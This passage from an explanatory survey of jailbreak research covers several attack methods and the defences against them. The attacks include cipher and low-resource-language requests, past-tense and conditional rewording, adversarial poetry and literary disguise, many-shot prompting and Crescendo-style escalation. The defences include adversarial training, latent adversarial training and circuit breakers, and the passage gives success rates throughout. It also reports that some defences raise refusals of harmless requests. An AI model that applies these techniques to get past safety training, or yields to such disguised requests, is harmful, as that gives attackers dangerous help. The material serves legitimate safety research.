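| Morse code | 0% | 86% | too few sensible answers | 55.3% |
| Caesar cipher (shifted alphabet) | 0% | 94% | too few sensible answers | 73.4% |
| ASCII (letters as numbers) | 48% | 100% | 37.2% | 68.3% |
| Ordinary English, presented as a code | 100% | 96% | 38.2% | 70.9% |

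GPT-3.5 seems to have resisted Morse code and the Caesar cipher only because it couldn't use them. Unfamiliar characters can't explain all of the prompts' success, however. All of these prompts presented the conversation as an exchange in code and included examples of unsafe answers, and the last row shows that this worked about as well when the text was ordinary English. The examples alone drew unsafe answers from GPT-4 only 1% of the time.

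Rare languages are a simpler test because they need no special framing. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into twelve languages and GPT-4's answers back into English. The requests succeeded 1.0% of the time in the original English, 53.1% in Zulu and 43.1% in Scots Gaelic. At least one of four low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) worked for 79.0% of the requests, compared with 11.0% for four languages with plenty of text, including Italian and Mandarin.

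These rates count any answer that engaged with the request, so they measure refusal better than they measure useful help. Souly and colleagues got mostly empty answers from the Scots Gaelic attack. In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of GPT-4's answers were unclear even by Yong and colleagues' more generous standard, often because the model only identified the language or translated the request.

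The same study found that Base64 worked on only 0.2% of requests, far less often than in Wei and colleagues' test of GPT-4, which used different requests. OpenAI may have trained the model against Base64 in the meantime, but if so, that training didn't protect it against requests in Zulu.

### Tense and other changes of grammar

Safety training can also fail when a harmful request is reworded in ordinary English. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rewrite and 88% when the attacker could try up to 20 rewrites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from zero to 53% with up to 20 rewrites. With a stricter grader, GPT-4o's 88% fell to 65%, still a very large increase.

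The future tense was less effective, with success rates of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models may have treated questions about the past as history, or their training data may have contained more harmful requests about future plans.

Reasoning offered limited protection. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 78% of the past-tense requests, although its answers tended to be less specific than other models' answers. Summaries of its reasoning sometimes described a request as potentially harmful and then treated it as historical. The rewording also weakened the filters in front of the o1 models, which blocked about 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

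Andriushchenko and Flammarion closed this gap by training GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense. When such refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attack's success rate on requests not used in training fell from 74% to zero, but the model's refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. When they made up only 2%, the model refused 6% of the borderline harmless requests, but the attack still worked on 24% of harmful ones.

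The past tense is one case of a wider problem. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, including questions, passives and conditionals. They tested 16 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters and tried each request ten times. Changing from a command to the most effective form raised the attack success rate by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The conditional was the most effective form against every model, so the increase didn't depend on choosing a different form for each one. Neither circuit breakers nor training models to recover from harmful openings fixed the problem.

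To find the cause, the team looked in Gemma 2 2B's activations for a component that responds to commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request not phrased as a command that it had previously answered, while strengthening random components did so for only 18% of them. Strengthening the command component also made the model refuse roughly half to two thirds of the borderline harmless requests it had answered. Weakening it in harmful commands removed 23% of refusals but produced harmful content in only 8% of cases. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend both on the harm in a request and on whether it is phrased as a command.

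Training data are a likely source of this dependence. Klerings and colleagues analysed three public training sets and found that commands heavily outnumbered other grammatical forms. Adding more varied grammar cut the highest attack success rate from 85% to 8% without reducing the model's general abilities. Consistency training applies a similar idea more broadly by teaching a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request.

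### Verse and other literary styles

Rewriting a request as a poem changes it much more than altering its grammar does. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models from nine companies. Twenty handwritten poems produced unsafe answers 62% of the time. The team also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test into verse, and the rate of unsafe answers rose from 8.1% to 43.1%. The second result is better evidence because each poem can be compared with its prose original.

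The effect varied so much between companies that the title's word "universal" is too strong. When requests were converted from prose to verse, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose.

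The experiment can't show which feature of poetry weakened refusals, because the poems combined rhythm, metaphor and imagery, and any of these could hide the aim of a request. The experiment also relied on one model and one set of instructions to write the verse.

Members of the same research group extended the test to prose styles in April 2026. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in five styles, including bureaucratic prose, theological debate and stream-of-consciousness memoir. Across 31 leading models, the success rate rose from 3.84% for the original requests to between 36.8% and 65.0% for the rewritten ones, depending on the style.

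| Model | Success rate of the rewritten requests |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% |

Three open-weight models graded every answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote. Human reviewers handled cases that the graders flagged as uncertain. The graders received the answer without the request, along with instructions to choose "unsafe" when in doubt.

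This method probably overstates the success rates. The graders couldn't see the request, so they couldn't check whether the answer gave the attacker what the original request asked for. The grades also don't measure whether the information is detailed or correct. Graders applied the same rule to the original requests, so doubtful cases alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. But a long literary analysis is harder to classify than a plain refusal, so the rule may have inflated the results for the rewritten requests more. All three graders were also among the models tested, which could bias comparisons between models if the graders judged answers like their own differently.

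The benchmark also does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar style. Each rewritten request set a task, such as interpreting a text or resolving a debate, and completing it involved producing the harmful content. As in other jailbreaks, the instruction to finish the task could have made models less likely to refuse. The results therefore show only that disguise and an added task together defeat many models.

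The models in this test also predate Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which mostly withstood fixed disguises.

### How stable refusals are under small changes of wording

Changing a single word can affect whether a model refuses a prompt. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless prompts that models refused and replaced one suspicious word in each with a more neutral synonym. This lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

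Alarming words seem to matter less when the request is clearly harmful. When Kwon removed them from harmful requests but kept the rest of the phrasing, a small Qwen model still refused every request. SmolLM2, which has weaker refusals, refused 59%, down from 66%. It refused only 12% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, so the harm itself had a much larger effect than the words did. The harmless prompts in the synonym experiment may have been more sensitive to wording because they were already close to the boundary between refusal and acceptance.

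Making a harmful request less direct can raise the chance that a model answers it much more than removing its alarming words does. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. With eight tries per request, Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

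To check whether indirect requests were simply milder ones that deserved an answer, Karne had two models grade the answers against the original request. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, both graders found at least one harmful answer, so most of the extra compliance was a real failure. Classifiers that screened requests before they reached the model tended to miss the same ones.

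Gemma's internal harm signal also weakened as the wording became less direct. This appears to conflict with the grammar experiments, in which Klerings and colleagues found that probes identified harmful requests about equally well in every grammatical form. One explanation is that a change of grammar usually keeps the words that name the harmful act, while indirect wording may only imply it. Another is that Klerings and colleagues measured the probes' accuracy, which was about 70%, whereas Karne measured the strength of the signal. A signal could weaken considerably and still be strong enough for correct classification.

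A model's refusal rate doesn't show how consistently it treats similar requests. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) assembled about 10,000 mostly harmless prompts by writing five paraphrases of each original. They matched each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted and measured how differently the model processed them. A large difference counted as confusion. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but the confusion rate was 40.9% for Mistral's refusals and 0.4% for Qwen's.

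That measure is only indirect evidence of inconsistency. Because the researchers accepted fairly loose paraphrases, a large difference in processing could also mean that the two prompts were less alike than they assumed. A simpler test would be to count how often a model refuses one version of a request and answers another.

### Why greater capability cuts both ways

GPT-3.5 apparently resisted some ciphers because it couldn't decode them. A model that can't decode a request can't give useful help with it, but it also can't recognise the harm in it. Better decoding helps a model resist these attacks only if the model also refuses harmful requests after decoding them.

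Bisconti and colleagues suggest something similar for poetry. On 20 handwritten poems, each answered once, GPT-5 gave two unsafe answers (10%), GPT-5 mini gave one (5%) and GPT-5 nano gave none. The smaller models may have failed to understand the metaphors, or they may have refused because the input was unusual. These counts are small, but the 1,200 requests converted into poems showed the same order, with rates of 6.1%, 3.7% and 1.5%. The pattern didn't hold for every company, since Grok 4 resisted the handwritten poems better than the smaller Grok 4 Fast.

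Size alone was also a poor guide to safety on the prose benchmark. GPT-5.4 Mini was safer than GPT-5.4, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which had resisted verse better than any other model, did worse than the two larger Claude models. The opposing effects of capability may partly explain why AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks.

### The jailbreak tax

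Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this loss. Dangerous instructions are hard to grade, so they used mathematics and biology questions with known answers and made models treat those questions as forbidden. In some tests they instructed or trained a model to refuse questions on the subject. In others they reworded harmless arithmetic problems to involve topics such as bombs, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused without added instructions or training.

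They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and counted the correct answers among those the model gave:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and its jailbroken answers are right 60% of the time, the tax is 25%.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. Having another model repeatedly rewrite the request reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, while some other methods had almost no effect. How well an attack prevented refusals didn't predict how much accuracy was lost. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, larger models didn't consistently lose less accuracy.

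A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that capability did matter. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), they applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to harmless science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The table shows average accuracy for the weakest and strongest models, with Opus 4.6 using its maximum amount of reasoning.

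| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

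The average tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6. Most of Opus's loss came from the cloning test. The ability to decode the ciphers seems to explain much of the difference between models, since accuracy on GPQA Diamond correlated strongly with decoding success (r = 0.79).

The two studies used different attacks, which may explain why their findings on capability differ. When another model rewrites a question, it can lose or distort details that even a better model can't recover, whereas a cipher preserves every detail for a model that can decode it. The 2025 study also tested models that had learned or been told to refuse the questions, while Zhu and colleagues used questions that models would normally answer.

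The risk depends more on how accurate a jailbroken model remains than on the percentage of accuracy it loses. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored an unmodified Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. An attacker who gets past a leading model's safeguards can therefore obtain better answers than an ordinary user gets from a slightly older model. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under an automated attack designed to evade classifiers.

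Jailbreaks may still substantially reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, nine jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by an average of 40% on biology tasks that required many steps and tool use. The agents often reverted to plain text when they were supposed to write in cipher, which a monitor could detect. A more skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better, so defenders can't count on a 40% loss.

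The evidence comes from one model family and uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so the study measures what an attacker would get after a bypass, not how likely the bypass is. Even so, a developer arguing that a model is safe to release can no longer assume that a successful jailbreak will make the model's answers much less useful, and would need to test this for the particular model, attack and task.

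## Many-shot prompting and gradual escalation

A model's answer depends on everything in its context window, the text it can read at once, so text long before a request can affect whether the model refuses it. Some attackers fill a prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. Others start a harmless conversation and move towards a harmful goal in small steps. Neither method needs to disguise the request with a cipher or a poem, and the model would often handle the final message safely if it came alone.

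### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a model will usually respond with the French translation. Models tend to be more accurate when given more examples.

A model's ability to continue patterns in its prompt can work against refusal. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes one long prompt containing an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real question at the end. A model normally still refuses after a few of these examples, or "shots", but after hundreds, an answer can become more likely than a refusal. This is a case of competing objectives, because the model has learned both to continue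 patterns and to refuse.

The attack became practical in 2023, when the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to millions. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested it on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). The attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On requests about subjects such as violence and deception, the rate of harmful answers had not levelled off even in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. In a separate test of yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the harmful answers.

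The examples could also cover different subjects from the final request. When that request was about deception, examples from a varied mix of other subjects worked about as well as examples about deception, but examples about discrimination alone failed. The models therefore seem to have picked up a general pattern of answering harmful questions.

### A power law for the number of examples

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples followed a simple formula:

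loss = C × n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a harmful answer, averaged over many requests. A lower loss means that a harmful answer is more likely. C sets the starting level, a sets how quickly the loss falls as examples are added, and K is a floor that the loss approaches. If K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic, and C determines the line's intercept and a its slope.

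Suppose the harmful answer is a single word, a is 0.5 and K is zero. The table compares a model with a C of 8 with one in which safety training has doubled C to 16.

| Examples | Loss, C = 8 | Chance of harmful answer | Loss, C = 16 | Chance of harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 1 | 36.8% |

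At four examples, the extra training cuts the chance of a harmful answer by a factor of more than 50, but an attacker can cancel the improvement by using four times as many examples. This is because doubling C multiplies the number needed by 2^(1/a), which is 4 when a is 0.5. Lowering a would help far more. If training left C at 8 but halved a to 0.25, the attacker would need 4,096 examples instead of 64 to bring the loss down to 1. If a fell to zero, adding examples would not reduce the loss.

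Anil and colleagues found that safety training mainly changed the intercept. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made harmful answers less likely at the start but did not reduce the slope. The team then trained models on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, paired with harmless answers. The slope still barely changed, and after the supervised version, attacks with up to 30 examples still became more effective as they grew longer.

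Delaying the attack can still help if an attacker would need more examples than fit in the model's context window. That protection is fragile because combining the examples with another jailbreak made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length tested. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to need fewer examples, because their likelihood of giving harmful answers rose faster as examples were added.

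The team found similar power laws for harmless tasks, which suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. If so, the attack may be hard to prevent without also making models worse at learning from legitimate examples.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) helps explain why the starting level matters less than it seems. It treats the examples as evidence about which task the model should perform. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 in favour of playing an assistant that answers everything, and that each example doubles those odds. Ten examples make the odds about even. If safety training lowers the starting odds to 1 to a million, it takes only twenty. In controlled experiments, Arora and colleagues suppressed a behaviour with fine-tuning or DPO, then tried to restore it with examples. Their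 more detailed formula accurately predicted when the behaviour would return.

### Defences against many-shot prompts

The simplest defence is a shorter context window, but that would prevent people from using a model on long documents. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers, reports more success with checking and altering the prompt before the model receives it. In one case, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

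Anil and colleagues give the details behind that figure. For a prompt with 205 examples, adding examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the attack's success rate only to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after it reduced the rate to 2%. They had not yet measured how much the warnings would reduce the model's usefulness on ordinary prompts.

Later work suggests that position explains much of the difference. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed example of a refused request to each prompt and varied its position.

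| Addition to the prompt | Model | Success rate without it | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples before the prompt | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 54% |
| Warnings before and after the prompt | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 2% |
| One refusal example at the start | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| One refusal example in the middle | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 42.5% |
| One refusal example at the end | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |

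The final example barely changed Llama's scores on general tests or how often it refused harmless requests. However, the attacks in this comparison were not designed to defeat the example, and an attacker who knew about it might find a way to weaken its effect.

Chen and colleagues also measured how the harmful examples affected activations in two small models. As they increased the number of examples from 1 to 16, the activations for the same final request moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. They argue that reading the examples has nearly the same effect as briefly fine-tuning the model on them, which would explain why a refusal example can push the activations back. Their derivation is an approximation that holds for small changes, so it makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it.

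Training can also do more than the 2024 results suggested. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including refusals after many-shot attacks and ordinary conversations. They also tested input sanitisation, where the model's host removes the special markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's. An attacker then has to mark the speakers in the invented dialogue some other way, as half of the attacks in the training data did.

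Unlike the training that Anil and colleagues tried, this fine-tuning flattened the slope, and on several test sets it eliminated the downward trend. In a test that tried to make the model insult its user, the original model gave acceptable answers 3% to 4% of the time after 48 examples, while the fine-tuned model did so 97% to 100% of the time. The fine-tuned model could still learn a new task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than the original. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the results to including attacks with substitute markers in the training, which did not carry over to new test sets without them.

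The researchers' prompts stayed below about 8,000 tokens, which is very short by current standards. On one test set, the slope had flattened but not disappeared, and they estimated that jailbreaks would start to work again at around 32,000 tokens. For that kind of request, the training may therefore have made jailbreaks require longer prompts without preventing them.

Larger commercial models now resist the basic attack fairly well even without these additions. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, it succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% of the time against DeepSeek-V3. Anil and colleagues had expected larger models to be more vulnerable unless developers fixed the problem. Anthropic told other developers about the attack before publishing it, so deliberate defences are a likely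 reason for the better results.

### Long contexts without harmful examples

In-context learning may not fully explain why many-shot attacks work. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful requests, preceding each request with different kinds of text in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Against the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. Even meaningless text could weaken refusal, and the total length of the context mattered more than the number of examples.

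Learning from examples could explain the effect of harmless questions and answers, since they show an assistant that answers everything. It doesn't explain the effect of meaningless filler, so length itself probably makes refusal less reliable in these models. Length was not the only factor, because the main experiments also included an instruction that encouraged the model to ignore its safety training. With an ordinary instruction, the models resisted much better, although attacks became more successful near the maximum length.

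Longer contexts don't always make models refuse less. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) examined models working as agents and found that their refusal rates changed unpredictably with the length, type and position of added text. Some models refused much more often once the context passed a certain length. General performance had also dropped sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models that can accept more than a million. A rise in refusals under those conditions may reflect confusion rather than greater safety.

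### Conversations that escalate step by step

In gradual escalation, the attacker may never state the harmful request in full, whereas many-shot prompts usually state it openly at the end. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced one such method, Crescendo. The attacker begins with an innocuous question on a related topic, then builds on the model's answers, asking for a little more each time. The researchers compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

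Defences that had looked almost perfect against single messages did badly against human attackers who could hold a conversation. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers to attack four specially defended versions of Llama-3-8B. Up to three people could try each request, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers compared the red-teamers' results on 240 harmful requests with those of six automated single-message attacks.

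The human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of all six automated attacks on the three defences that the team could test both ways. On the fourth, a closed system called Cygnet, humans succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Successful attacks took about 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

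Li and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because it changes two things at once: the attackers were human, and they could send several messages. About 92% of the successful human attacks used more than one message, but the experiment can't show how many would have worked with only one. *MultiBreak* (2026) provides a closer comparison because it used automated attacks and the same harmful aims in both conditions. It found that conversations exposed more failures than single messages, including through prompts that looked harmless on their own.

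### Recent measurements

Unequal numbers of attempts and lenient graders distort comparisons of these attacks too. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five automated methods under their original conditions, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model and used each method's own grader. It then limited every method to ten exchanges and counted a success only if three graders agreed. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

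| Method | Success rate under original conditions | Success rate under equal, stricter conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 18.3% |

Crescendo had the lowest success rate under the original conditions but the second highest when the attacks were compared under equal conditions. Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door had appeared stronger largely because of lenient graders. Under the stricter conditions, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o 67.3% of the time, and GPT-5 was much more resistant than GPT-4o.

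Some models released in 2026 still fail fairly often when the attacker can retry. *CoFiBreak* (2026) found that Crescendo succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 10.7% of requests with one attempt each and 40.9% with ten. The study's own automated method reached 13.2% and 52.8% against the same model, and 45.3% and 89.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers developed these conversations against a small Llama model and replayed them unchanged, so an attacker who adapted to each model's answers might do better. The later Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 resisted most automated attacks.

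The security company Cisco published a broader comparison of 15 commercial models, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). Depending on the model, attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time with single messages and between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time in conversations. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. However, all three Amazon Nova models had lower rates in conversations, so adding turns doesn't always help an attacker.

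Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, and its test left out the filters and other protections of finished products. The company also calculated the success rates for single messages and conversations from separate collections of attacks, so a difference between them could reflect the choice of attacks as well as the number of turns. The academic studies are better evidence for the effect of conversation itself, but their results and Cisco's both suggest that a low success rate for single messages doesn't guarantee a low rate for conversations.

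### How earlier text changes refusal

Persistence alone can weaken refusals. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had three open-weight models each talk to a copy of themselves that kept pursuing a harmful goal. Each conversation opened with a request either for specialised medical advice or about building weapons. An automated classifier judged between 85% and 100% of the models' first replies to be safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%.

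After the first 30 to 40 messages, the classifier generally rated more of the attacking copy's messages as safe, while the replies continued to get less safe. If replies depended only on the latest message, they should have become safer too. A plausible cause is that earlier requests and partial concessions remain in the context. The evidence is limited to two requests and one classifier, which may have missed harmful intentions in indirect wording.

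Experiments on a model's activations give more direct evidence that earlier text matters. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful content. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the defended version, compared with an average of 3.8% for single-message attacks in earlier tests.

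The researchers took the final harmful answers from five successful jailbreak conversations and gave them back to the models with different amounts of the earlier conversation. A probe classified each token's activations as harmful or not. As the researchers included more earlier turns, the probe classified fewer tokens of the same answer as harmful. The largest drop usually came from adding one earlier exchange. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt statement of the harmful goal, the activations moved back towards the harmful region.

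This differs from the persona attack that Chua and colleagues studied, where the harm signal remained strong while the model wrote its answer. In an escalating conversation, the signal seems to weaken, which would explain why a defence that relies on it fails. However, the probe was trained only on single requests, so some of the drop may occur because the probe is less accurate on long conversations.

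Bullwinkel and colleagues also put an entire conversation, including the model's earlier answers, into one user message. The activations hardly changed, and the jailbreak generally still worked. The effect therefore came from the accumulated text, regardless of who had written it or whether it came in separate turns. An invented dialogue in a many-shot prompt can affect a model for the same reason.

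The refusal example that Chen and colleagues placed at the end of a prompt also worked against both attacks. It reduced Crescendo's success rate to zero on all four models they tested, including GPT-4o, where the rate had been 46.0% on one set of requests and 100% on another. Text near the end of a prompt can therefore restore a refusal that earlier text weakened.

Safety training and testing have often used short, single requests, so weak refusals in long contexts are another case of mismatched generalization. A filter that reads only the latest message can also miss a harmful aim that is visible only across several messages, so some newer classifiers read the whole exchange.

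## Training methods that strengthen refusal

Many jailbreaks work because safety training covered too few kinds of input or changed only how the model begins its answers. Developers have tried to fix this by training models on attacks, by disrupting the internal states that lead to harmful answers, and by teaching models to reason about safety rules. These methods can sharply reduce the success of known jailbreaks. It is harder to keep the model useful and to maintain its resistance when attackers change their approach.

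### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers search for disguised requests that a model answers, train it to refuse them, and then attack the new version. Ideally, they would find the parameters θ that minimise

average over requests x of [ max over t in T of loss(θ, t(x), y) ]

where y is the desired answer, here a refusal, and the loss is large when the model gives that answer a low probability. T is the set of disguises open to the attacker, and the maximum selects the one that works best against the current model.

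Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues explain in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that developers can judge whether a given disguise leaves a request harmful but can't search all possible disguises in advance. Developers train against the attacks they know, and attackers look for others.

R2D2, a version of the small model Mistral 7B, is an example of the problem. Its developers trained it against GCG, an automated search for adversarial suffixes. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) compared R2D2 with the ordinary chat version of Mistral and with a version that used the paper's own method, circuit breakers.

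| Test | Ordinary Mistral | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of suffix search (GCG) | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Success of requests in other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Success of rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Success of a supplied harmful opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

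R2D2 resisted the attack used in its training and did well against requests in other languages, but rewritten requests still worked more than half the time. It also became worse at conversation, though this may be partly because it did not receive the same chat training as ordinary Mistral.

### Latent adversarial training

Different disguises may affect a model's activations in similar ways. If so, training a model to resist changes to its activations could protect it from disguises that nobody has written yet. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested this idea using harmful requests that each came with a refusal, y, and a harmful answer, z. If h stands for the activations for a request, training alternates between two steps:

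1. Keep the parameters fixed and find a small change d that minimises loss(h + d, z), which makes the harmful answer as likely as possible.
2. Keep d in place and adjust the parameters to minimise loss(h + d, y), so that the model refuses anyway.

Limiting the size of d stops the attack from completely overwhelming the model. The team attacked four layers at once, added a similar attack on the numbers that represent the input text, and used ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities.

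On Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training reduced the success rate of suffix search from 19.7% to 0.9% and that of supplied openings from 48.8% to 6.8%. Ordinary refusal training reduced them to 3.9% and 13.5%. Rewriting by another model succeeded 8.9% of the time before either kind of training, 14.3% after ordinary refusal training, and 3.3% after latent adversarial training. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones.

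The method also takes much less computation than searching for attacks in text. On Llama 2, it took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2's method took more than 6,500 times as much. Suffix search and rewriting both adapt to their target, so the low success rates show resistance to more than fixed prompts. However, Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand, with some difficulty.

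### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers act on the harmful answer instead of the request. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model must pass through similar internal states to write bomb-making instructions, however an attacker asks for them. Their method trains the model so that these states no longer lead to a usable answer.

The training data consist of harmful text, which should trigger the disruption, and harmless text, which shouldn't. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the old activations for comparison. Training then minimises

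a × max(0, cosine similarity of old and new activations on harmful text) + b × distance between old and new activations on harmless text

Suppose the original model's activations for a piece of harmful text are (4, 3). If they don't change, the similarity is 1. Moving them to (5, 0) reduces it to 0.8, and moving them to (−3, 4), which is perpendicular, reduces it to zero. The maximum in the formula stops training from pushing them further. Training starts with all the weight on disrupting harmful text (b is zero) and ends with a and b equal.

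A model that already refuses well is hard to train this way because it seldom enters the harmful states that the training requires. Zou's team solved this by removing the harmful requests from the data and keeping only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the harmless text so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests.

On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate over ten tests, including one with plain requests, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and conversation quality barely changed. But the refusal rate for harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Protection also depended on the kinds of harm in the training data. Training only on cybercrime carried over to other harms less well than training on broader categories.

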